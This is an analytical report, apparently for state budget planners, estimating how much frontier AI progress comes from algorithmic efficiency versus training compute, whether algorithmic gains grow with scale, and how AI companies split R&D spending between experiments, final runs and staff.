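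Suppose one laboratory's training recipe is twice as efficient as its rival's, and it uses ten times as much compute. Its model performs as if it had twenty times the rival's compute. A regression that assumes equal recipes attributes the whole difference to the tenfold gap in compute, and so overstates compute's effect. If compute actually grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the estimated efficiency gain will be only about 1.7-fold a year.

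The bias can also make the estimated rate too high. A laboratory that is short of chips may work harder on efficiency, so the best recipes may tend to be used in small training runs.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and wrote that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. If that refers to the exponential growth rate, growth of 3 times a year would become about 1.13 times, and the algorithmic share would fall from 44% to 8%. The published intervals don't allow for this extreme case.

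### The "secret sauce" study

The strongest evidence against the claim that algorithms supply half of frontier progress comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), who dropped the assumption of equal quality. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute.

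Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They estimated this regression:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Unlike raw scores, they don't bunch up near 0% and 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", a lasting advantage of one company over others, and the remainder covers what is specific to a single model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute.

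Shared progress over the study meant that a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. Nearly all of this gain appeared between the first and second of the study's three periods, and the estimate for the third is no higher than for the second.

The differences between developers were much larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. The estimated advantage for OpenAI and Anthropic is roughly nine or ten times, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true advantage could be nil. Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for compute and release period. The causes could include specialisation, fine-tuning or experiments that turned out well or badly.

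Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, while nearly half was specific to individual models. The 80% to 90% figure applies to the frontier, which the study represents with Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last.

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
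| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute and developer. Compute's share of each model's score rose from 77% to 88%.

This comparison depends heavily on the two models chosen. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, an increase far above the usual trend for such a short period. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the study's data for the first period, but GPT-4 had come out in March 2023 with about 26 times its training compute, on Berg and Ho's estimate. The GPT-4.5 figure, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside guess from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and it is ten times Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released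 at about the same time. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose compute came from that website, and scaling remained the main source of frontier gains.

If GPT-4.5 really used a tenth of the compute assumed, scaling's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the total. Changing the starting point affects the split more. Compute grew about twentyfold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, and in the regression that increase would account for about 1.0 in log-odds, against 0.7 for shared progress, or a split of roughly 60 to 40.

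The study's estimate of shared efficiency progress also fits the "half" claim quite well. The first and last periods are about 19 months apart at their midpoints, so a 7.5-fold gain works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, algorithms would supply 47% of progress. The study's 80% to 90% figure instead concerns why one particular model scored higher than another that had far less compute.

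Ho and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in their own paper. From growth rates, they attributed 42% of progress to algorithms, but when they compared particular pairs of models, algorithms accounted for only 5% to 40% of the improvement. The share was 7% between an early 2018 transformer and GPT-3, because compute grew so much in those years.

For models behind the frontier, efficiency matters most. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could reach a modest score of 15%. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold during the study among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. This result is more useful than the frontier result to a government that wants to match last year's models.

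The slope of 0.79 is also an average over mostly small models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the group closest to the frontier, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47. The study's conversion formula then puts shared progress at about 50 times, or about 11 times a year, instead of 7.5 times. Scaling would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Sixty-one models are too few to establish the higher rate, but the difference shows how much the result depends on which models are included in the regression.

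The most serious limitation for a programme planned today is that the data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models because the data do not include the compute used for reasoning. With them included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. On the capability scale in Ho and colleagues (2025), every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was behind the frontier when it came out, scoring 2.09 against 2.28 for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1.

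### How much comes from data and post-training

Even a correct rate of "algorithmic progress" would not show how much of the progress came from better algorithms. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that design changes explain so large a gain, because the two models' designs are fairly similar. It attributes much of the gain to better data, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily and add synthetic data generated by other AI models.

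One way to use such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they record the omitted teacher compute as an efficiency gain. Distillation cannot explain all of the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress. It is also more useful for reaching existing capabilities with less compute than for exceeding them.

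Data quality may also explain part of the "secret sauce". Microsoft, which has one of the largest estimated advantages, trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is more sceptical, though its writer admits to having no experience of training language models. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the right settings for it, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms in this narrow sense would supply only 16% of progress.

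The writer checked this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The writer attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to running the hardware more efficiently. These are guesses chosen to fit the total. If they are about right, data supplied 45% and learning algorithms 35% of the improvement that did not come from cheaper hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale.

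The same essay raises the problem that efficiency figures from inside the laboratories may include gains that outsiders have already counted as added compute. Suppose a company adds chips and its cluster falls from 60% of its rated speed to 40%, because the larger network is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring the cluster back to 60%, the company might reasonably record a gain of 1.5 times from better methods. An outsider who had already counted all the new chips at 60% would count the same improvement twice by adding this gain. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, but it is unknown whether his guess includes such gains.

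Counting post-training raises the estimate. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including training it to follow instructions and to reason. Ho and colleagues (2024) left it out, and later studies capture only part of it, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Epoch AI lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times from single post-training techniques, and about 10 times from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Aschenbrenner cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the same underlying GPT-4 went from completing 5% of tasks to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later post-training and better tools.

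Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for these gains. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it. If that figure is right, and separate from a gain of 3 times a year in pre-training, the two multiply to 9 times a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10. But some of the improvement comes from spending more compute on post-training, and reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Calling all of it algorithmic would overstate the contribution of research.

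The distinction between data and algorithms affects whom a budget office has to pay. If better data produced most of the measured gain, a ministry that can't hire leading researchers could spend more of its research budget on contracts with data suppliers, although it would still need people who know which data to buy.

### The range the evidence allows

With training compute growing four to five times a year, Epoch AI's 80% interval for efficiency gains implies that algorithms, data and post-training together supplied 30% to 74% of frontier progress. Half is a reasonable central figure for past progress, though Epoch AI's best guess implies about 60%. Learning algorithms alone probably supplied well under half, and the sceptical estimate of 16% is hard to rule out.

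## Algorithmic gains that depend on the size of the training run

The yearly rates in the previous section are based on the assumption that a better method saves every developer the same share of compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the most important methods of the past decade save a far larger share in large training runs than in small ones. If this is right, much of the progress credited to new methods came from running two older ones on more chips, and the value of a new method to a government depends on how much hardware that government has.

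### Parallel lines and diverging lines

If we redraw the opening section's graph to show a model's error instead of its capability, with both axes logarithmic, each method's line is roughly straight and slopes downwards. Some improvements move that line to the left without changing its slope, so one that halves the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP also halves it at 10²⁶. An engineer can measure the gain in a cheap run and expect it to hold in an expensive one.

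A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the gap between old and new widens as runs grow:

compute efficiency gain = k × (training compute)^s

Here k is a constant and s measures how fast the gain grows with compute. If the lines are parallel, s is 0. If s is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute doubles the gain. The lines may also cross, in which case the new method does worse than the old one in runs smaller than the crossing point.

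### Most changes saved little

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they varied one component of a small transformer at a time and recorded the compute needed to reach a fixed error. Moving one normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced that compute by a factor of 1.87. Replacing an older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) with the now standard one reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The compute needed differed by less than 5% between schedules for the size of those adjustments.

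The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gives 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small runs, whereas Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

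### From the LSTM to the transformer

An LSTM reads text in order and updates a running summary, so each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer compares each word directly with all the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once during training. This parallel processing keeps many chips busy, an advantage that FLOP counts don't measure.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million to see whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They estimated that 1.9 of each error score is unavoidable for any model, because text is never fully predictable, and subtracted that amount. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

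The slopes of the two lines give the exponent s. The transformer's remaining error falls in proportion to compute^−0.093, and the LSTM's to compute^−0.067. To match a growing transformer, the LSTM's compute must therefore rise as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Dividing by the transformer's own compute leaves a gain that grows as:

gain ∝ (transformer compute)^0.39

The two measured points are consistent with this. A transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to cut the remaining error from 3.4 to 2.5. With an exponent of 0.39, the gain should therefore rise by a factor of 27^0.39, or 3.6, and the measured gain rose by a factor of 3.7.

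At this exponent, a tenfold larger run multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.5. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage grows by about 70% a year without any new algorithmic discoveries. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers switch to transformers in 2018, make no other algorithmic changes, and still appear to make steady algorithmic progress until 2025 because their runs keep growing.

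This apparent progress depends on using the LSTM as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one whose components they had reverted to older designs. The two scaling curves were almost parallel, so the gain from the newer components barely grows with the size of the run. A programme starting today would already use transformers, so the past growth in their lead over LSTMs doesn't show how much further research will add.

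### Chinchilla rebalancing

The other scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token of text (a token is a word or part of one), so with a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Developers call this equal growth "Chinchilla scaling" and the switch to it "Chinchilla rebalancing".

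Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain by assuming that the 2022 scaling law is correct and calculating how much compute the older rule wastes. Applying it at several sizes gives:

| Training compute | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (their frontier for 2023) | 3.7× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7× |
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3) | about 250× |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the runs used to derive either rule, so only its rough size is informative. But it shows how a mistake that barely matters in a small run can ruin a large one. This may also explain why the correction took two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error did little harm until runs became very large, and that exposing it required many expensive runs.

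### The total, and its revision

The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. A revised version of the paper lowers this to 3,360-fold.

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 3.7× |
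| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Scale-dependent share, on a logarithmic scale | 89% | 88% |

The revision lowers the average efficiency gain from 2.23 times a year to about 2.1. The total gain is sensitive to the experiments behind it. It halved between the earlier version, whose largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters, and the revision, which extended the range to 20.5 million. The scale-dependent share, which matters most for dividing a budget, hardly changed.

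### A test with GPT-2

In a smaller experiment, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on changes to the transformer itself. For *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They classified some methods in advance as "compute-dependent", meaning that the main benefits come in large runs, and others as "compute-independent". They then compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same error.

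| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Three other methods combined | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some calculations within the network, and sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Both wasted compute in the smaller model and roughly broke even in the larger one. (The larger models with these methods actually reached a lower error than the baseline. Under the paper's definition their gains should therefore be above 1, so the values in the last column look slightly too low.)

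Under the classification, the gain from the combined methods should have stayed constant, but it fell by almost half. Only two model sizes were tested, both tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the decline continues at larger scales. Still, the result shows that a gain can shrink as well as grow with scale, so a programme that tests a method only in small models may overestimate its benefit in larger ones.

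### How far the result can be trusted

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Small errors in the slope compound when extrapolated that far. If s were 0.30 instead of 0.39, the estimated gain would be 2.8 times smaller after a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues give a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold for the total gain, depending on the assumptions.

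The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier work on speech models supports their result, since it also found a steeper scaling slope for transformers. Several other studies found that changing a model's design hardly affects the slope, so the transformer may be an exception.

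Another objection is that Gundlach and colleagues tested few innovations. In the LessWrong discussion of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one commenter argued that if two changes produced 91% of the gain, nobody can tell what a third would do. Some of the untested methods may well be scale-dependent too. For mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token, Gundlach and colleagues used a constant gain of 2 times. Another commenter cited experiments suggesting gains of 3 to 6 times. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought cites two studies, with estimates of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ widely in size, but a gain that grows with compute would further raise the scale-dependent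 share of progress.

The experiments leave out most of the effect of data, which may change differently with scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports tests that combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Runs this small miss much of what newer designs contribute, according to the essay, including the stability that makes very large runs possible. The benefit of carefully chosen data may shrink as models grow, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped small runs but did harm with enough compute.

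The largest gap in the evidence concerns post-training. Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A small model that almost never succeeds has almost no correct attempts to learn from. Forethought thinks the method probably works better at scale for this reason, but knows of no study that measures the gain against training compute. Epoch AI doubts that scale-dependent methods explain how models improved over the past year or so, when training compute did not grow much.

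There is fairly strong evidence that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, at least across the sizes tested, but the evidence that most algorithmic gains also grow with scale is much weaker, particularly for the reasoning models that now lead the field.

### Finding a method that only works at scale

Suppose a new method has the transformer's exponent of 0.39 and matches existing methods at 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how it would compare with them in two-week runs by programmes of different sizes. The calculations use the H100's 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation from the hardware section.

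| H100 equivalents | Training compute | Compute the new method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²² FLOP | 6 times as much |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | The same |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | One sixth |

The method is worth as much as 500,000 extra chips to the largest programme, or $22.5 billion at Berg and Ho's price per chip. It is worth nothing to the smallest programme, where a researcher would probably discard it after one test.

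A more careful researcher could run the test at several sizes. The new method would need 36 times as much compute as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP but only 6 times as much at 10²², and extending that trend would show that it needs less compute than the old one in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper slope on just eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, though they already knew which method to test. The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments in this way. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have.

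Small experiments can also overstate an idea's value. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A programme with only small machines can therefore discard a good idea or adopt a bad one, and a large cluster reduces both risks.

Forethought argues that larger experiments also make skilled judgement less important. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly in a large run today that researchers could hardly miss it. A state that struggles to hire the best researchers therefore has a reason to reserve part of a large cluster for experiments. This argument applies only to methods whose advantage is already large at that scale, and researchers still have to come up with those methods.

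### What this does to the next dollar

Any algorithmic discovery is worth more to a state with more chips, and the difference is larger when the gain grows with the size of the training run. A state that buys a large cluster also gets the full benefit of the transformer and Chinchilla scaling without funding the research behind either, because researchers published both. If the benefits of data selection do shrink with scale, a smaller programme has more reason to spend on it.

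The result also affects r, the returns to research. Researchers have estimated r by comparing past research effort with the whole rise in efficiency, so their estimates attribute to research gains that came from larger runs. Using the earlier version of the experiments, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute grew, with a 155-fold gain if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about half the larger one. Holding compute fixed at a higher level would give a different fraction, so half is only an illustration.

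In the opening section's example, r was 1 and $100 million of research raised efficiency by 0.2%, while the same money spent on chips added 0.1% to a programme's $100 billion of hardware. If r is 0.5, the research raises efficiency by only 0.1%, and that programme gains the same from research as from chips.

That calculation assumes that future research will resemble past research. Forethought notes that larger runs might also lead to methods that nobody could have recognised before. If so, past returns would be a poor guide to future returns and could understate them. A government would have to pay for the larger runs before it could find out whether they lead to such methods.

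## What algorithmic research consumes: people, experiments and chips

AI companies spend most of their algorithmic research money on chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their R&D compute spending, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. Among Chinese developers, they took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to testing new ideas, generating synthetic data, training models that were never released, and other research.

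### How the estimates work

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on R&D compute before they could sell shares. They did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the models:

cost of a run = training compute ÷ (rated chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For most models, Denain and Wu assumed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They put utilisation at 15% to 35% for most training and the rental price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. They compared each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because a developer pays for a model months before it comes out.

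MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated final-run spending went on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, though that is too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. The total is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI puts it at $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024. If the twelve-month total was higher, the final-run share was lower than 22.6%.

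Z.ai's share may also be too high, because the disclosed total covers only computing it bought from outside suppliers, not research on its own machines.

The OpenAI estimate relies on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to Epoch AI, they listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put OpenAI's actual research compute costs for 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the period was three years, the share spent on final training runs falls from 9.6% to about 8%. If OpenAI incurred only the listed $1 billion, the share rises to 12%.

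Most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Running 60,000 H100s for 120 days at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $350 million. The final runs for all the models OpenAI released in the period cost roughly $480 million.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of arithmetic performed (FLOP) are probably different. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to find errors and machines sit idle between tests. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would account for 17% of FLOP at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax, so experiments would still use most of the compute.

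Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation and Z.ai's share doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it.

### Compute's share of all costs

Epoch AI also compared compute with the other costs of running an AI company:

| Cost | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
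|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-sale documents. Those for Anthropic come from The Information's report of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

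Newer disclosures suggest that Anthropic's 70% is too high. The projections implied a loss of $5.2 billion for 2025, but the company's prospectus shows an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The two losses are not quite comparable, because the $5.2 billion leaves out depreciation. But if revenue was $4.5 billion and compute cost $6.8 billion, as in Epoch AI's estimate, total costs were above $12.5 billion and compute was at most 54% of them. The extra costs may include some compute, which would raise that share.

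Compute also seems to have made up about half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts those costs at $34 billion, based on audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Some of the payments to Microsoft may not have been for compute, and OpenAI also had other suppliers, but the amount is consistent with the roughly $17 billion that OpenAI's plan for 2026 implies it spent on compute in 2025.

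Compute spending is still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of 55% of its $16.286 billion revenue on compute and infrastructure, based on figures EconoTimes reported from the public filing. That total does not separate research from serving customers, so it can't be used to update the shares for final runs. Anthropic has since proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other laboratories adopt the idea, a ministry could compare its own split with theirs directly.

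A state programme without customers would need little compute for serving them. For MiniMax and Z.ai, applying Denain and Wu's shares to Epoch AI's cost figures gives an approximate split between the three budget lines from the opening section:

| Budget line | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 17% | 9% |
| Experiment compute | 58% | 63% |
| Staff | 25% | 28% |

The periods don't match exactly, the staff figures include people who do no research, and purchased data is missing. Even so, both companies spent more than two dollars on experiment compute for each dollar of pay. If a ministry's research budget covered only salaries, it would leave out most of what these companies spend on research.

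### The research production function

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used one for algorithmic research:

improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The quality of existing algorithms, measured as compute efficiency |
| K | Research compute |
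| L | Research labour |
| F(K, L) | The research effort that compute and labour produce together |
| λ | The penalty for doing more research at the same time; 1 means no penalty |
| φ | How past progress affects the difficulty of new progress |
| θ | A constant for overall productivity |

If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the pace of improvement by only 41%, because teams duplicate work or have to wait for each other's results. A programme that doubled its effort but ran for half as long would achieve only 71% as much.

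If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. When φ is 0, for example, doubling A halves the percentage growth that a given effort produces. The returns to research in the opening section, r, equal 1/(1 − φ) if λ is 1, so r is 1 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is −1.

The equation for F determines how far chips can make up for missing researchers:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

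Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, F takes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is 0, F depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

Suppose a state wants to match a company's research effort but can hire only half or a tenth as many researchers. The next table shows how much research compute the state would need, as a multiple of the company's. The calculations weight compute and labour equally at the company's starting point.

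| Elasticity of substitution | With half the researchers | With a tenth of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 1 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.89 | 2.1× | 24× |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

If the elasticity is 2.58, a rich state can make up for a shortage of researchers by spending more, but if it is 0.5, the state's research effort would fall short of the company's even with unlimited chips.

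### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The years they list for each company add up to 25.) They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips for the research they want to do. This leads to an equation they could estimate:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

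If the wage doubles relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means companies would use about six times as much compute per employee as before.

They then considered an objection to this baseline version. As models grow, an experiment that tells researchers something about the largest model may have to grow too. So they replaced research compute in F with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

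near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller tests. If a test at one thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. In this version, a state that doubles the size of its final run without adding research compute can do half as many useful experiments.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and near-frontier experiments was estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

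The estimates differ because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply, and companies used much more compute per employee, which looks as if they were substituting compute for staff. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace costly experiments with more staff.

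For a state short of researchers, both estimates favour buying chips, but for different uses. If the estimate of 2.58 is right, the state should use a large part of its cluster for experiments, to compensate for the researchers it can't hire. If the true value is close to zero, experiments beyond what its few researchers can handle are wasted, and the extra chips should go into the final training run. Each additional researcher would be very valuable in that case, because the number of researchers would limit the whole research effort.

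Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Check | Baseline version | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in all cases. That is hard to accept for the baseline version, since one change in how compute prices are calculated takes the elasticity from far above 1 to slightly below it. At an elasticity of 0.89, a state with a tenth of a company's researchers needs 24 times the company's research compute, instead of 2.5 times. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but its standard error of 0.67 is too large to rule out values below 1.

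The data on labour are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They treat all employees as equally good, which matters for a state that struggles to hire the best people. None of the four companies tried frontier research with a tenth of the usual staff, so applying 2.58 to that case goes well beyond what the data cover.

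### Whether research compute is a third of training compute

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, because The Information had reported a 1:3 ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this their coarsest variable.

The spending data give very different ratios. OpenAI's $3 billion for "training" was far more than the roughly $480 million spent on its released models. Whitfill and Wu measure training compute by adding up the compute of known models, so the ratio comparable to theirs is experiment compute to final training runs.

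| Company | Experiment compute for each dollar of final runs | Multiple of the assumed one third |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $9.40 | 28 |
| Z.ai | $7.10 | 21 |
| MiniMax | $3.40 | 10 |

These ratios would be smaller in FLOP if experiments had lower utilisation than final runs. Even if their utilisation was half as high, OpenAI's ratio would still be 14 times the assumed value.

If research compute was always 28 times the assumed amount, the estimated elasticity would not change, because the constant in the regression absorbs the difference. Whitfill and Wu allow each company its own constant. But the estimate would be distorted if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time. Suppose the wage rose tenfold relative to the price of compute over the period. If the ratio also rose tenfold, the baseline elasticity would be 3.58 instead of 2.58. If the ratio fell tenfold, it would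 be 1.58.

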